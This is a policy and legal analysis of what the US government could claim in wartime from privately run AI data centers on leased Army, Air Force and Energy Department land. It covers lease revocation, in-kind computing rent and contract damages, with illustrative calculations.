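# Wartime government claims on privately run AI compute on federal land

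## Private data centers on federal land and what a wartime claim means

The US Army, the Air Force and the Department of Energy are offering private companies long leases on federal land to build and run large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Each data center is a campus of halls full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The companies finance and construct the buildings and sell the computing time, while the government keeps ownership of the land. This report is about what the government could take from these private data centers in a war.

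Owning the land only partly settles what the government could control or use at a private data center in wartime. The chips belong to a company, often not the one that signs the lease, and the work running on them may belong to still other companies. A wartime claim is any legal power that would let the government control or use more of a data center in a war or crisis than it does in ordinary times. US law provides several such powers, which differ considerably in speed, cost, and what the government would hold at the end.

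### What the agencies have offered

The programs stem from Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. In it, he told the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find suitable federal sites, streamline environmental reviews and lease the land competitively for projects of 100 megawatts or more, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*. That is enough electricity for at least 100,000 households. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* describes the service's leasing plan as a response to this order and to an earlier Trump order on AI. The Biden administration had also told the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for AI data centers, in an order that Trump's July order revoked, as DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on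 4 military installations* notes.

The Air Force acted first, in October 2025, by offering parcels for up to 50 years at Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. It expected to choose companies in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. In April 2026 it added 4,700 acres in Alaska, at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. It wanted up to 12 data centers there, according to the magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*, and bids were due on June 29. In late September, a caption in WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) still described the Eielson land as the site of a "potential future data center".

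The Army followed with a request dated January 21, 2026, published in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). An enhanced-use lease is a long lease of military land that the service wants to keep but is not using, and 10 U.S.C. 2667 authorizes the Army to grant one. The request covered Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. In March the Army picked two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). It picked Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company jointly owned by funds managed by KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army projected first operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September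 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

Its largest offer came on November 19, 2026, with land at nine bases:

- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington

Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, puts the total at thousands of acres. The leases would run for 25 years, half the term of the January offer, with a possible extension, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. This time the Army's priority is power plants. A company may propose a plant alone or with a data center beside it, but not a data center alone. The plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid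 failure and sustain it for 14 days. For data centers, the Army's first preference is a hardened, isolated campus built for Top Secret work, and its second is a large commercial one for AI, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Bids are due on January 18, 2027.

The Energy Department leases under different laws, mainly the Atomic Energy Act. By March 2026 it had issued solicitations for four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky (Doran, Morton and colleagues, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, 2026).

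### Whether anyone has signed

In August 2026, the Chinese financial journalist 李 wrote in *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power") that most of the projects other than Fort Bliss and Dugway were still at the bidding or evaluation stage, without formal contracts.

The evidence on Fort Bliss and Dugway conflicts. The Army called the deal "not yet final" in March, and an Army spokesman told CoStar in May that negotiations were continuing. That same month, the local member of Congress wrote to the Secretary of the Army about the "proposed" lease at Fort Bliss (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). Dugway was also still a proposal at the end of August, with an environmental review to come before any work, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. But In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, dated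 December 7, 2026, reported that the Fort Bliss land "has been leased" to Carlyle and cited another reporter's view that two of the military projects are real deals.

The Army conditionally selected the same number of companies, two, in March, so that may be a loose description of the same event. A signed lease at Fort Bliss is possible, but the Army's own statements do not confirm it, and there is less evidence for one at Dugway. The same article describes even the Fort Bliss site as open desert where the administration plans to build. Whether a lease is signed matters in practice for wartime claims, because the Army can still bargain over emergency terms in an unsigned lease.

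### Who owns what

The phrase "the data center" is misleading in law because it covers property that may have half a dozen owners. The Army's January request, which BidPulsar's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* reproduces, called for a company to design, finance, build, own, operate and eventually decommission the project. One company could do all of that, but more often a developer leases the land, puts up the building and rents space to an operator, which owns the chips and sells or uses their computing time. The operator's customers bring their own software and data.

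| Layer | Likely owner | What control of this layer alone would give the government |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The United States | A say over who may be there |
| Building and cooling | Developer | Shelter for machines, but no computing |
| Power plant | Developer or an energy company | Electricity for the base, and a means of shutting the data center down |
| Accelerators and network | Operator | Raw computing capacity, as long as power and skilled staff stay |
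| Software and model weights | AI lab or operator | A working AI model, which can also run elsewhere |
| Customers' data | Each customer | Information, some of it under separate legal protection |

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. They are stored as files, so an AI lab with a copy elsewhere could lose the whole campus and still have its model. An operator that loses 100,000 accelerators has to buy new ones.

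The published figures for Fort Bliss suggest that the split between building and chips exists there too. 李, citing the Financial Times, gives a planned investment of about $2 billion for each of the two projects. El Paso Electric, the local utility, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Army officials had confirmed plans for a data center with a projected demand of 3 gigawatts. If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 3 gigawatts would run 1.5 million of them, and $2 billion would provide about $1,300 for each. High-end accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so either the $2 billion pays for a small first phase or someone other than Carlyle will buy most of the chips. That buyer would matter most in a claim on computing power and might not be a party to the Army's lease. At Dugway, KSL found that the Army had not described what technology the data center would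 use.

### An example campus

To put numbers on a claim, suppose a developer leases about 1,400 acres of an Army base, close to the size of the Fort Bliss parcel, and builds a data center that draws 1 gigawatt. The developer owns the building and the power plant. A cloud company, which sells computing over the internet, operates the data center and owns the accelerators. Its main customer is an AI lab that trains and runs its models there, and smaller customers rent the remaining capacity.

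One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts for each accelerator, counting its share of the cooling and other equipment, the campus holds about 500,000 accelerators:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 500,000

The campus's 500,000 accelerators can supply 12 million accelerator-hours a day, where an accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour. If the government took a tenth of the campus, it would have 50,000 accelerators drawing 100 megawatts, the size of the smallest project that Executive Order 14318 covers.

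All of these figures are illustrative. The 2 kilowatts per accelerator is a round number, and actual power use changes with each generation of chips. At 1.5 kilowatts, the same campus would hold about 667,000 accelerators. The example campus falls between the two projects furthest along in size. The Fort Bliss project would be three times as large if it reached its projected demand. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe that opposes the Dugway project, says the project would use 500 megawatts, half as much as the example.

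### What a government might want from it

"Taking" a data center could mean at least five things, and they call for quite different powers.

The government may only want to stop a particular use of a data center. Suppose officials learn that one of the cloud company's smaller customers is working for an enemy. They need that customer off the machines, but they don't need the machines themselves. Cutting off the customer's account would be enough. Cutting the power would also work, but it would shut out other customers too.

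The government may want to occupy the site for reasons unrelated to AI. A mobilizing base needs room for troops and supplies, so 1,400 fenced acres with a power plant would be attractive to its commander, and the accelerators would take up space the base needed.

A more modest aim is priority in the queue. The military, as a customer, wants the cloud company to run its urgent job before anyone else's. The company's staff still control the machines, and the AI lab's paused training run resumes when the urgent job is done.

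If the government ran its own work on the machines, it would need more than a place in the queue, because it would also control what software is on them and who may go near them. Demand for this already exists. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, and an Army fact sheet quoted by KSL links the Dugway project to "drone swarms and next-generation command and control". In an emergency, the military might want 50,000 accelerators for months to run secret programs on secret data, in halls that weren't designed for secret work.

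Last, the government may want the AI lab's models. A trained model that plans logistics or finds flaws in an enemy's software could be worth more to it than the chips. The campus being on federal land hardly matters for this aim, because the model belongs to the lab, which is only a customer of the tenant, and the government could run a copy in one of its own data centers.

No single legal route serves all five aims or covers every layer of ownership. The Army may get some computing power without using emergency powers, since The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army will receive a dedicated portion of each center's capacity in exchange for the lease. If the government wants its work done first, it can use a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which a supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders. The chips stay with their owner. Requisition, meaning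 compulsory taking or use with compensation, can give the government control of the machines, but not the engineers who keep them running. A standby contract, which the government would activate in a crisis, could cover staff and models as well if the companies agree to it in peacetime.

The government's powers as landlord apply to the land. On the example campus, the Army could end the lease and get its 1,400 acres back without gaining any computing time on the accelerators.

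## What the government can do as landlord

Whether the Army could end the lease on the example campus would depend on the terms it had agreed to. The statute behind Army and Air Force leases, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets the landlord revoke a lease but also lets it waive that power. The services have usually waived it when a private company was going to build something expensive. In 1976, Congress removed a separate rule that covered emergencies.

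### The conditions in section 2667

Under the current text of *Leases* in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of a military department may lease out property that is under the department's control, is not currently needed for public use, and is not excess. Property is excess when an agency has no further need for it.

The words "for the time" limit what the Secretary may lease, and the Air Force has read them as a condition that applies on the day it signs. They don't end a lease automatically if the Army later needs the land. That need gives the Army a reason to end the lease, but its power to do so must come from somewhere else. Congress dropped the condition in 2000 and restored it in 2008, so some existing leases never had to meet it.

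Paragraph (b)(1) limits a lease to five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer one will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Under (b)(3), the lease must let the Secretary revoke it at any time, unless the Secretary finds that omitting this power will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Under (b)(2), the lease may give the tenant the first right to buy the property if the government revokes the lease in order to sell.

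A 50-year lease without free revocation therefore needs two findings, and both are easy to make. *Defense Infrastructure* (2011), a report from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, examined nine enhanced-use leases. Seven left out the government's power to revoke at any time. Six of those contained a sentence declaring that the omission served defense or the public interest, and the seventh didn't mention the matter. The military service involved couldn't produce any analysis behind the finding in any of the seven cases. The Army has already made much of the same claim for the data centers. When it announced the Fort Bliss and Dugway selections, David Fitzgerald, its deputy under secretary, credited the projects with "bolstering our national security".

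The Air Force has told interested companies that it might lease land for more than 50 years based on the same kind of finding, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*. Congress has been a little warier of long terms, and in December 2022 it ordered guidance on when a section 2667 lease of more than 25 years is appropriate. The Army's November 2026 offer is for exactly 25 years, which does not exceed that threshold, though the Army may have had other reasons for the shorter term.

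### The emergency clause that Congress removed

Until 1976 the statute also required every lease to be revocable during a national emergency declared by the President, even if the Secretary had given up the general power to revoke it.

This exception was narrow on paper, but the United States had been in a declared national emergency without a break since March 9, 1933, as the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency found in *Emergency Powers Statutes* (1973). Four proclamations were in force: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's from the Korean War, and two of Nixon's. Together they kept 470 provisions of federal law in effect, and the committee complained that nobody in government had a complete list of them. Section 2667 was one of the statutes the committee catalogued.

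When the leasing law was passed in August 1947, the emergency had already lasted 14 years, so the Army could always have used the emergency clause. Even if a Secretary left the right to revoke at will out of a lease to satisfy a tenant, the emergency clause would have restored it.

The National Emergencies Act of September 1976 ended the powers that rested on the old proclamations, required presidents to renew any new emergency every year, and repealed the leasing clause. The committee was worried about presidential power in general, and leases were a minor item on its list. The most likely explanation for the repeal is that Congress removed the clause along with other standing emergency powers.

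Congress removed the requirement that leases include a right to revoke in wartime, but it did not forbid such a clause. The Secretary may still lease on any terms the Secretary thinks will promote the national defense, and those terms could include that right. The Army kept the old rule in its own regulations. Under *32 C.F.R. Subpart C*, a lease could omit the right to revoke at will, but "in any event" the Secretary of the Army could revoke it during a national emergency. The Army withdrew the whole set of regulations in July 2019, explaining in *Real Estate* (2019) that their content was internal and that current policy was in internal documents. It is unclear whether those documents include the emergency rule.

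Anyone drafting such a clause today would want a narrower trigger than "national emergency". Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, so the Army could again revoke a lease with the old wording on any day it chose. A declaration of war or a mobilization order would be a more believable condition, and a developer could at least estimate its likelihood.

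### Why lenders resist revocation

Military officials told GAO that they left out the right to revoke leases at will because developers borrow to build, and commercial lenders won't lend on a project that the government might end before the loan is repaid.

The problem is worse on leased federal land because the lender can't take the land as security. It can take only the tenant's interest: the buildings, the income and the remaining years of the lease. Revocation could wipe out all three at once.

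Suppose the developer of the example campus borrows $10 billion over 20 years, and the lender puts the chance of an uncompensated revocation at 2% a year. The chance of at least one revocation during the loan is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

At ordinary interest rates, a lender would not accept a one-in-three chance of losing its security. If it stood to lose the whole balance, it would need about $200 million in extra interest in the first year just to cover the risk. The loan and the 2% are hypothetical, but they show why an emergency clause that seems remote to an Army lawyer can keep a project from getting financing.

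One possible compromise is a lease like the one GAO reviewed at Naval Base San Diego, which had no free revocation but let the Navy terminate if it required the property for federal use. A developer signed that lease, and its termination right is close to a wartime clause. Another compromise would let the Army revoke in a war if it pays off the loan. The Antideficiency Act is an obstacle to this because it bars agencies from committing money that Congress hasn't appropriated. GAO found that the Army had violated the act at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey with an open-ended promise to cover an escrow agent's liabilities, and an unfunded promise to repay $10 billion would be much harder to defend. Section 2667 also sets a $500,000 limit on the annual payments a lease can require from the military.

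If the Army needs property it has leased out and can't revoke the lease, it may have to rent the property back, as it did at Fort Sam Houston in Texas. In 2001 the Army leased three large, run-down buildings there to a developer, who was to renovate them as offices for private tenants. After the September 11 attacks the Army restricted access to the base, which made private tenants harder to find. It then moved several of its own organizations to the base and ran short of office space. None of the leases let the government terminate for convenience, meaning for its own reasons when the tenant had done nothing wrong, so the Army rented back nearly all of the renovated space. By 2010 it expected about $198 million in benefits over 50 years instead of $253 million, and nearly all of the $198 million would be a share of the rent it was itself paying.

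GAO noted that the buildings stood in the interior of the base, surrounded by Army activities, where the military was fairly likely to need them later. The military is less likely to need the site of a data center on the edge of a desert range.

### What leases and solicitations provide

Neither service appears to have published a signed lease for an AI data center. The closest available comparison is the U.S. Army's *Ground Lease* (2003) for private housing around Monterey, California. It falls under a different statute for military housing, but it also runs for 50 years and supports large private loans.

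The table compares its terms with what is known of the Army's January 2026 data center request, based on the notice in SAM Daily, the summary by Doran and colleagues, and DefenseScoop's account of the attachments.

| Term | Monterey housing lease | January 2026 data center request |
|---|---|---|
| Early end by the Army | Only for a serious default that the tenant and lender fail to cure | Not covered in the notice |
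| Inspection | 24 hours' notice in business hours; no notice if military necessity requires entry | Army has inspection rights |
| Access | Commander may limit it for security or military necessity | Bidders must submit a security plan |
| Buildings during the lease | Tenant owns them | Tenant owns them |
| Buildings at the end | Pass to the Army without payment | Tenant restores the land to its earlier condition |
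| Equipment | Tenant may remove its machinery before the lease ends | Tenant decommissions the project |

In the Monterey lease, the Secretary "unconditionally and irrevocably" waives any present or future right to terminate for convenience. The government can still terminate if the tenant defaults, but the process is slow. The tenant has 90 days to fix the default, the lender has another 90, and the termination notice takes at least 15 more, for a minimum of 195 days. The tenant then has 90 days to hand over the buildings. A commander who needed the site for a war would therefore wait more than nine months, and could use this process only if the tenant had already broken the lease.

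The sample lease attached to the Army's January request should show what rights the government has, if any, to revoke the data center leases. The notice doesn't summarize the sample, but under its terms, bidders accept the sample lease by submitting a proposal and can't negotiate its substantive terms. The winning bidders have therefore accepted, in principle, any emergency clause it contains. If it has none, the Army would have to change the sample lease to add one, which the notice allows before an award. The Army also posted a sample lease with a June 2026 request for power plants, the U.S. Army's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026). The public notice for the first five Air Force bases, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), doesn't cover revocation either. Under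 that notice, the government may buy computing services from the projects but has no obligation to.

On a base, the government's fastest power as landlord is control of the gate. At Monterey, the commander may limit access for military necessity, though the lease calls for best efforts not to interfere unnecessarily. The Army is in default if it shuts the tenant out for more than five days, unless it barred people under its authority over military matters. That exception could cover most of what a commander would want to do in a war.

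Closing the base's gate would disrupt a data center less than a housing estate, however, because customers reach a data center by fiber-optic cable. A closed gate would keep out technicians, spare parts and perhaps fuel, but the data center would keep serving the same customers until enough equipment failed. Some sites may also be outside the gate. The U.S. Air Force plans to move the fence where feasible so that data center staff can come and go without passing through base security. Where it can't, staff must meet the base's security requirements.

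The landlord's power to approve subleases may matter more. At Monterey the tenant needs the Secretary's written approval for most subleases and transfers, and for any change of use. With similar terms on the example campus, the developer couldn't rent its halls to a cloud company without the Army's consent. The Army could make its consent depend on promises about who the customers are, or about what happens in a war. Because the cloud company owns the accelerators and has no lease with the Army, requiring such promises may be the Army's best chance to bind it.

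### Ending the lease on the example campus

If the Army kept a wartime right to revoke its lease and used that right, what it got back would depend on which model the lease followed.

Under the Monterey terms, the buildings would pass to the Army 90 days after termination, without payment. So would the tenant's own "related personal property", along with software used to run the site if the tenant could legally transfer it. On a housing estate, that property presumably includes things like appliances and maintenance records. In a data center, the parties could disagree about whether it includes cooling controls and network equipment. It wouldn't include the cloud company's accelerators, because the lease covers only what the tenant owns.

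The cloud company would therefore start moving its equipment out. Clearing 500,000 accelerators in 90 days means removing more than 5,500 a day, which would be a huge job in peacetime and perhaps impossible during a mobilization. Any left in their racks when the Army took over the halls would still belong to the company. The engineers work for the company and could leave with it. The AI lab would copy its model weights elsewhere and wipe the originals, probably in the first week.

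Under the January request's terms, the Army might not even get the halls. The request requires the tenant to restore the land before the lease expires, and the notice doesn't cover early termination. A tenant that abandoned half-emptied buildings might leave the Army to pay for demolition.

Any of these results might suit a commander who needs only the land, but after a revocation the government would lose the chips and the people who run them.

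### What breaking the lease would cost

If the lease has no wartime clause and the Army evicts the developer anyway, the Army has broken a contract. The Army's former regulations allowed for this possibility. Under *Military requirement for real estate under grant*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a lease or other grant was to end on its own terms "unless military necessity requires other action", and the next sentence dealt with avoiding claims for damages. The developer probably couldn't stop the eviction, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears large contract claims against the government, awards money and doesn't ordinarily order an agency to honor a lease.

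The government's main defense would be the sovereign acts doctrine. Under this doctrine, the United States owes no damages when a public and general act it takes as lawmaker happens to stop it from performing a contract. In the classic case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), Horowitz had bought silk from the government and lost money when the federal railroad administration halted freight shipments of silk. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the halt applied to everyone's silk.

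*United States v. Winstar* (1996) narrowed the sovereign acts defense. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress outlawed that treatment in 1989, the buyers sued, and the Court held the government liable. Justice Souter, writing for a plurality, reasoned that an act is not "public and general", as the defense requires, if a substantial part of its effect is to free the government from its own contracts. Even when an act is general enough, the government must show that the act made performance impossible and that the contract hadn't placed this risk on the government.

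If the Army orders one developer to clear one parcel, it is acting as a landlord and would owe damages. An order closing every military base to civilians after an attack looks much more like the silk embargo, and a developer shut out for a month would probably recover nothing. A wartime statute canceling all private leases on bases is the hard case. It would be general in form, but its whole purpose would be to release the government from its contracts, which is roughly why the government lost in *Winstar*. The government would also struggle to argue that the parties to a lease on an Army base had never considered war.

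Contract damages aim to put the injured party where performance would have left it. Suppose the developer makes a profit of $1 billion a year from the example campus, before loan payments, and the Army evicts it after five years. At a discount rate of 8%, the profits from the 45 years left on the lease would be worth about $12 billion at the time of eviction. The award could be much smaller, because a court would subtract whatever the developer could earn by other means and would demand good evidence for profits so far ahead. These figures are illustrative, but they are far larger than any in GAO's cases. At Hill Air Force Base in Utah, officials feared a $41 million claim because the Air Force had promised a developer a site free of tenants and a military maintenance center was still on it.

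With a valid wartime clause, the same eviction would not be a breach, and the government would owe no contract damages. The developer and its lenders would bear the $12 billion instead. A separate claim for constitutional compensation might remain, depending on what the Army took.

Payment would be slow. The Veterans Affairs Department terminated a 65-year lease at Fort Howard, Maryland, in August 2009 because the developer hadn't started on a promised clinic. The developer sued a year later. Judge Firestone upheld the termination in *Fort Howard Senior Housing Associates, LLC v. The United States* (2015), almost six years after it happened. The court had earlier dismissed the developer's money claims because the developer hadn't first submitted them to the government's contracting officer, as the Contract Disputes Act requires. The Monterey lease refers to the same act for disputes. The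 delay would help a government at war, which could take the land immediately and argue about the price afterward. Judgments are generally paid from a standing Treasury fund, so the Army could break a lease without having the money in its budget, although it probably couldn't have promised that money in advance.

### The wartime right in airport deeds

Federal law already has an example of a reserved wartime right. After the Second World War, the government gave hundreds of surplus military airfields to cities and counties. The deeds let the government retake control of an airport during a national emergency declared by the President or Congress. Under the conditions now in 49 U.S.C. 47152, it pays no rent for the property it gave away, but it pays its share of the upkeep and a fair rent for improvements that the airport built without federal help.

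Airports write this right into their own tenants' leases. Law Insider's *National Emergency* reproduces a clause that makes an airport lease subject to the right of the United States to use the property in war or declared emergency. A small-plane hangar lease in Law Insider's *Federal right to reclaim* ends if a federal agency takes over the whole airport for more than 90 days in a row. The airport authority then owes the tenant nothing more, but the tenant keeps any claim against the United States.

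This is a right to use the property, which suits a data center better than a right to end the lease. On the example campus, the Army could take over the halls and power plant for the length of a war, pay rent and then hand them back. A lender would still dislike it, but income would continue and the lease would survive. The Army would have to make sure that the developer's agreement with the cloud company contained a matching clause, as the hangar lease does. Otherwise, it would again control the building but not the chips inside, which belong to someone else.

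The government has less bargaining power with data center developers, though. The cities received their airfields free or nearly free, so they could hardly object to a condition. A developer must pay fair market rent and can build on private land instead, so the Army would probably have to offer something in exchange for the right, such as lower rent.

### Energy Department sites

This history does not bind the Energy Department. Doran and colleagues explain that the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act let the department sell, lease or otherwise dispose of land it acquired for atomic energy purposes. Before leasing, it considers its mission needs, environmental conditions and the interests of nearby communities and tribes.

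The Atomic Energy Act mentions leasing only briefly, in a long list of general powers. The Department of Energy Organization Act has a fuller provision for sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring, but like section 2667, it covers only property that the department doesn't need when it signs the lease. Under section 2667(b)(3), a military lease is revocable unless the Secretary makes a finding that revocation should be left out. Neither energy law appears to have an equivalent, so a wartime right would exist at Oak Ridge or Paducah only if the department wrote one into the lease.

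## Rent paid in computing power or electricity

Section 2667 also lets the military services take rent in goods, works or services instead of money (in-kind consideration). The Army wants computing power as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway, and it would already have that capacity when a crisis began. But the law ties the minimum rent to the value of the land, which is a tiny part of a data center's value.

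### Whether computing can count as rent

Under paragraph (b)(4) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2667. Leases*, the tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease interest, in cash or in kind. The Secretary of the service determines that value, which is roughly what a willing tenant would pay a willing landlord when neither is under pressure. In its January 2026 request, the Army kept the right to reopen talks with a winning bidder if it thought the rent should be higher, according to SAM Daily. The rent can therefore still change after selection, when most other lease terms cannot.

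Paragraph (c)(1) lists nine kinds of in-kind consideration, including repairs, new buildings and utility services. It doesn't name computing, but three of the nine might cover it.

Item (C), the "provision of facilities" for the Secretary's use, clearly includes a finished hall with power and cooling where the Army could install its own accelerators. It is a weaker basis for accepting computing time on machines that a cloud company owns and can remove, because "facilities" usually means buildings and other fixed structures.

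The best fit is item (F), which allows "other services relating to activities that will occur on the leased property" if the Secretary considers them appropriate. Computing is the main activity at a data center, so computing for the Army is plainly related to it. The item gives "industrial process optimization" as an example, which goes well beyond property upkeep, and Congress left the judgment to the Secretary. Both points weigh against the objection that most of the list is about upkeep and that courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones around it. The list also begins with "may include", so it probably isn't exhaustive.

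Item (I) covers new "industrial plant equipment" on the leased property, including new technology, but only if the federal government becomes the owner. The phrase traditionally means machine tools and similar factory equipment, so applying it to accelerators would stretch its usual meaning. If that reading were accepted, the Army would be in the strongest position for a war, because it would own the chips and keep them when the cloud company left.

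The tenant owes the rent whichever item the Army relies on. On the example campus, the tenant is the developer, which owns no accelerators. It would have to buy computing time from the cloud company and pass it on to the Army, or require the cloud company to supply it as a condition of renting the halls.

### The $500,000 cap

If the rent doesn't cover enough computing, the Army might want the lease to guarantee it more at an agreed price. But paragraph (b)(7) bars a lease from having the service rent property back for more than $500,000 a year, or from otherwise committing the service or the Defense Department to annual payments above that amount.

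At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the $500,000 cap would cover about 28 accelerators for a year. Renting a tenth of the example campus, or 50,000 accelerators, would cost $876 million a year, more than 1,700 times the cap.

The cap applies to payments by the government, so it doesn't limit the computing that the Army receives as rent. It may also allow a lease to give the Army an option to buy capacity, since the Army doesn't commit to pay anything until it exercises the option, though lawyers could dispute that reading. A separate purchase contract with its own appropriation would avoid the dispute, and the Army could use one for standby access to a larger block of capacity.

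The U.S. Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson*, which covers all three Alaska sites, lets the government buy computing or power from the projects, but only under separate contracts. Bidders may not count on these purchases in their plans, and each project must be viable on its commercial customers alone.

### How the two services want to be paid

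The Army would take no cash rent from data center developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway, according to an Army spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. It would instead receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities", worth at least as much as the cash it gave up, and the developers could sell the rest. The spokesperson described the taxpayer's return as "massive cost avoidance", because the Army would get data processing without paying for it directly.

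The Army has also considered taking electricity or new infrastructure on the base as rent instead of computing power, according to CoStar. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity and the military would have a more secure portion, The Texas Tribune reported. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* describes the Army's share as a percentage of each facility's capacity. None of these accounts gives the percentage, which the Army may still have been negotiating.

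The U.S. Air Force's *Commercial Data Center RFI*, an earlier request for ideas about Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, described a possible lease with no cash rent. The tenant would have paid with equipment to keep the base powered, and part of the data center might have processed data for the government.

The U.S. Air Force has since moved toward charging rent in money. By September 2025 it was "primarily seeking ground lease payments", according to its *AFCEC-25-R-0002 NOTICE OF INTENT* (2025). In its request for five bases the next month, it asked for monetary consideration, although it still mentioned "cash and/or in-kind consideration" in its answers to the public. For Alaska it expects at least fair market value in cash, according to its *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. In answers to bidders there, it ruled out in-kind rent and said it had no current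 intention of running its own work in the data centers. The rent could be a fixed sum, a share of the project's income, or both.

The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use of the data centers at the first five bases. A unit that wanted computing time would have to negotiate an agreement separate from the lease. The leases would therefore provide the Air Force with no computing power at the start of a war.

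The service would also struggle to convert its rent into computing power. Under section 2667, cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the service can spend it only as Congress appropriates. The money can pay for property maintenance and construction, facility leases, utilities, and administrative costs, and at least half is reserved for the base that earned it. An Air Force base could repair its roofs with rent from a data center, but it probably couldn't buy time on the tenant's accelerators. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* likewise promises Edwards backup power connections and a share of revenue for facilities such as gyms and chapels.

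### How much computing the land would buy

Suppose the 1,400 acres of the example campus are worth $20,000 an acre as undeveloped land, and a landlord expects annual rent of 6% of the land's value. An accelerator-hour sells for $2, as before. The two prices and the 6% rate are round numbers for illustration.

1,400 acres × $20,000 = $28 million

$28 million × 6% = $1.68 million a year

$1.68 million ÷ $2 = 840,000 accelerator-hours a year

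840,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 96 accelerators

The rent would give the Army the use of 96 of the campus's 500,000 accelerators all year, or about one in 5,200. If the Army used all this computing time at once, it would have the whole campus for an hour and 41 minutes. The share is small because the campus could sell $8.76 billion of computing a year at the same price, and almost all of that would pay for chips, power, buildings and staff.

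Developers pay much more for land where they can get a large supply of electricity soon. If such land is worth 100 times as much, or $2 million an acre, the rent rises to $168 million a year, enough to keep about 9,600 accelerators running all year, just under 2% of those on the campus. The table shows the number of accelerators at different prices.

| Land value per acre | Annual rent | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
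|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.68 million | 192 | 96 | 48 |
| $200,000 | $16.8 million | 1,918 | 959 | 479 |
| $2 million | $168 million | 19,178 | 9,589 | 4,795 |

An appraiser would have trouble justifying the bottom row for an Army parcel. Much of the premium for powered land is for the power, and the developer of the example campus supplies its own. The Army's January request also required projects to be viable without Army contributions.

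These results are hard to reconcile with reports that the Army will keep a meaningful share of capacity. A tenth of the campus's capacity would be proper rent only for land worth more than $10 million an acre. The discrepancy has several possible explanations.

The percentage may be small. Even 1% of the example campus would be 5,000 accelerators, worth about $88 million a year. That is over 50 times the rent on the undeveloped land, but bidders competing for a site may offer more than the minimum. A percentage of capacity also resembles the share of income the Air Force is willing to accept in Alaska, except that the Army takes its share in computing.

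The Army may receive space in the data center instead of working machines. If finished halls rent for $150 a month per kilowatt, excluding electricity, $168 million a year would pay for about 93 megawatts, or 9% of the campus. The Army would then have to buy some 47,000 accelerators to fill the halls. The Texas Tribune's description of a more secure portion of the data center fits this arrangement, but the Army spokesperson's phrase "computation capabilities" suggests that the machines are included.

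The Army may instead plan to pay for part of its capacity under another contract. The lease terms are not available, but the Army seems more likely to receive a small percentage of the capacity or a block of halls than tens of thousands of working accelerators in exchange for desert land.

The price the parties put on computing matters as much as the price of the land. If the developer counts each accelerator-hour at a list price of $4 while other customers pay $2, the Army gets half the computing it should. An analyst at Academy Securities, an investment bank, warned in CoStar's report that non-cash rent makes a project harder to value. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Truthout that developers could get a "sweetheart deal" on the land. If the Army undervalued the land, it would also receive less computing.

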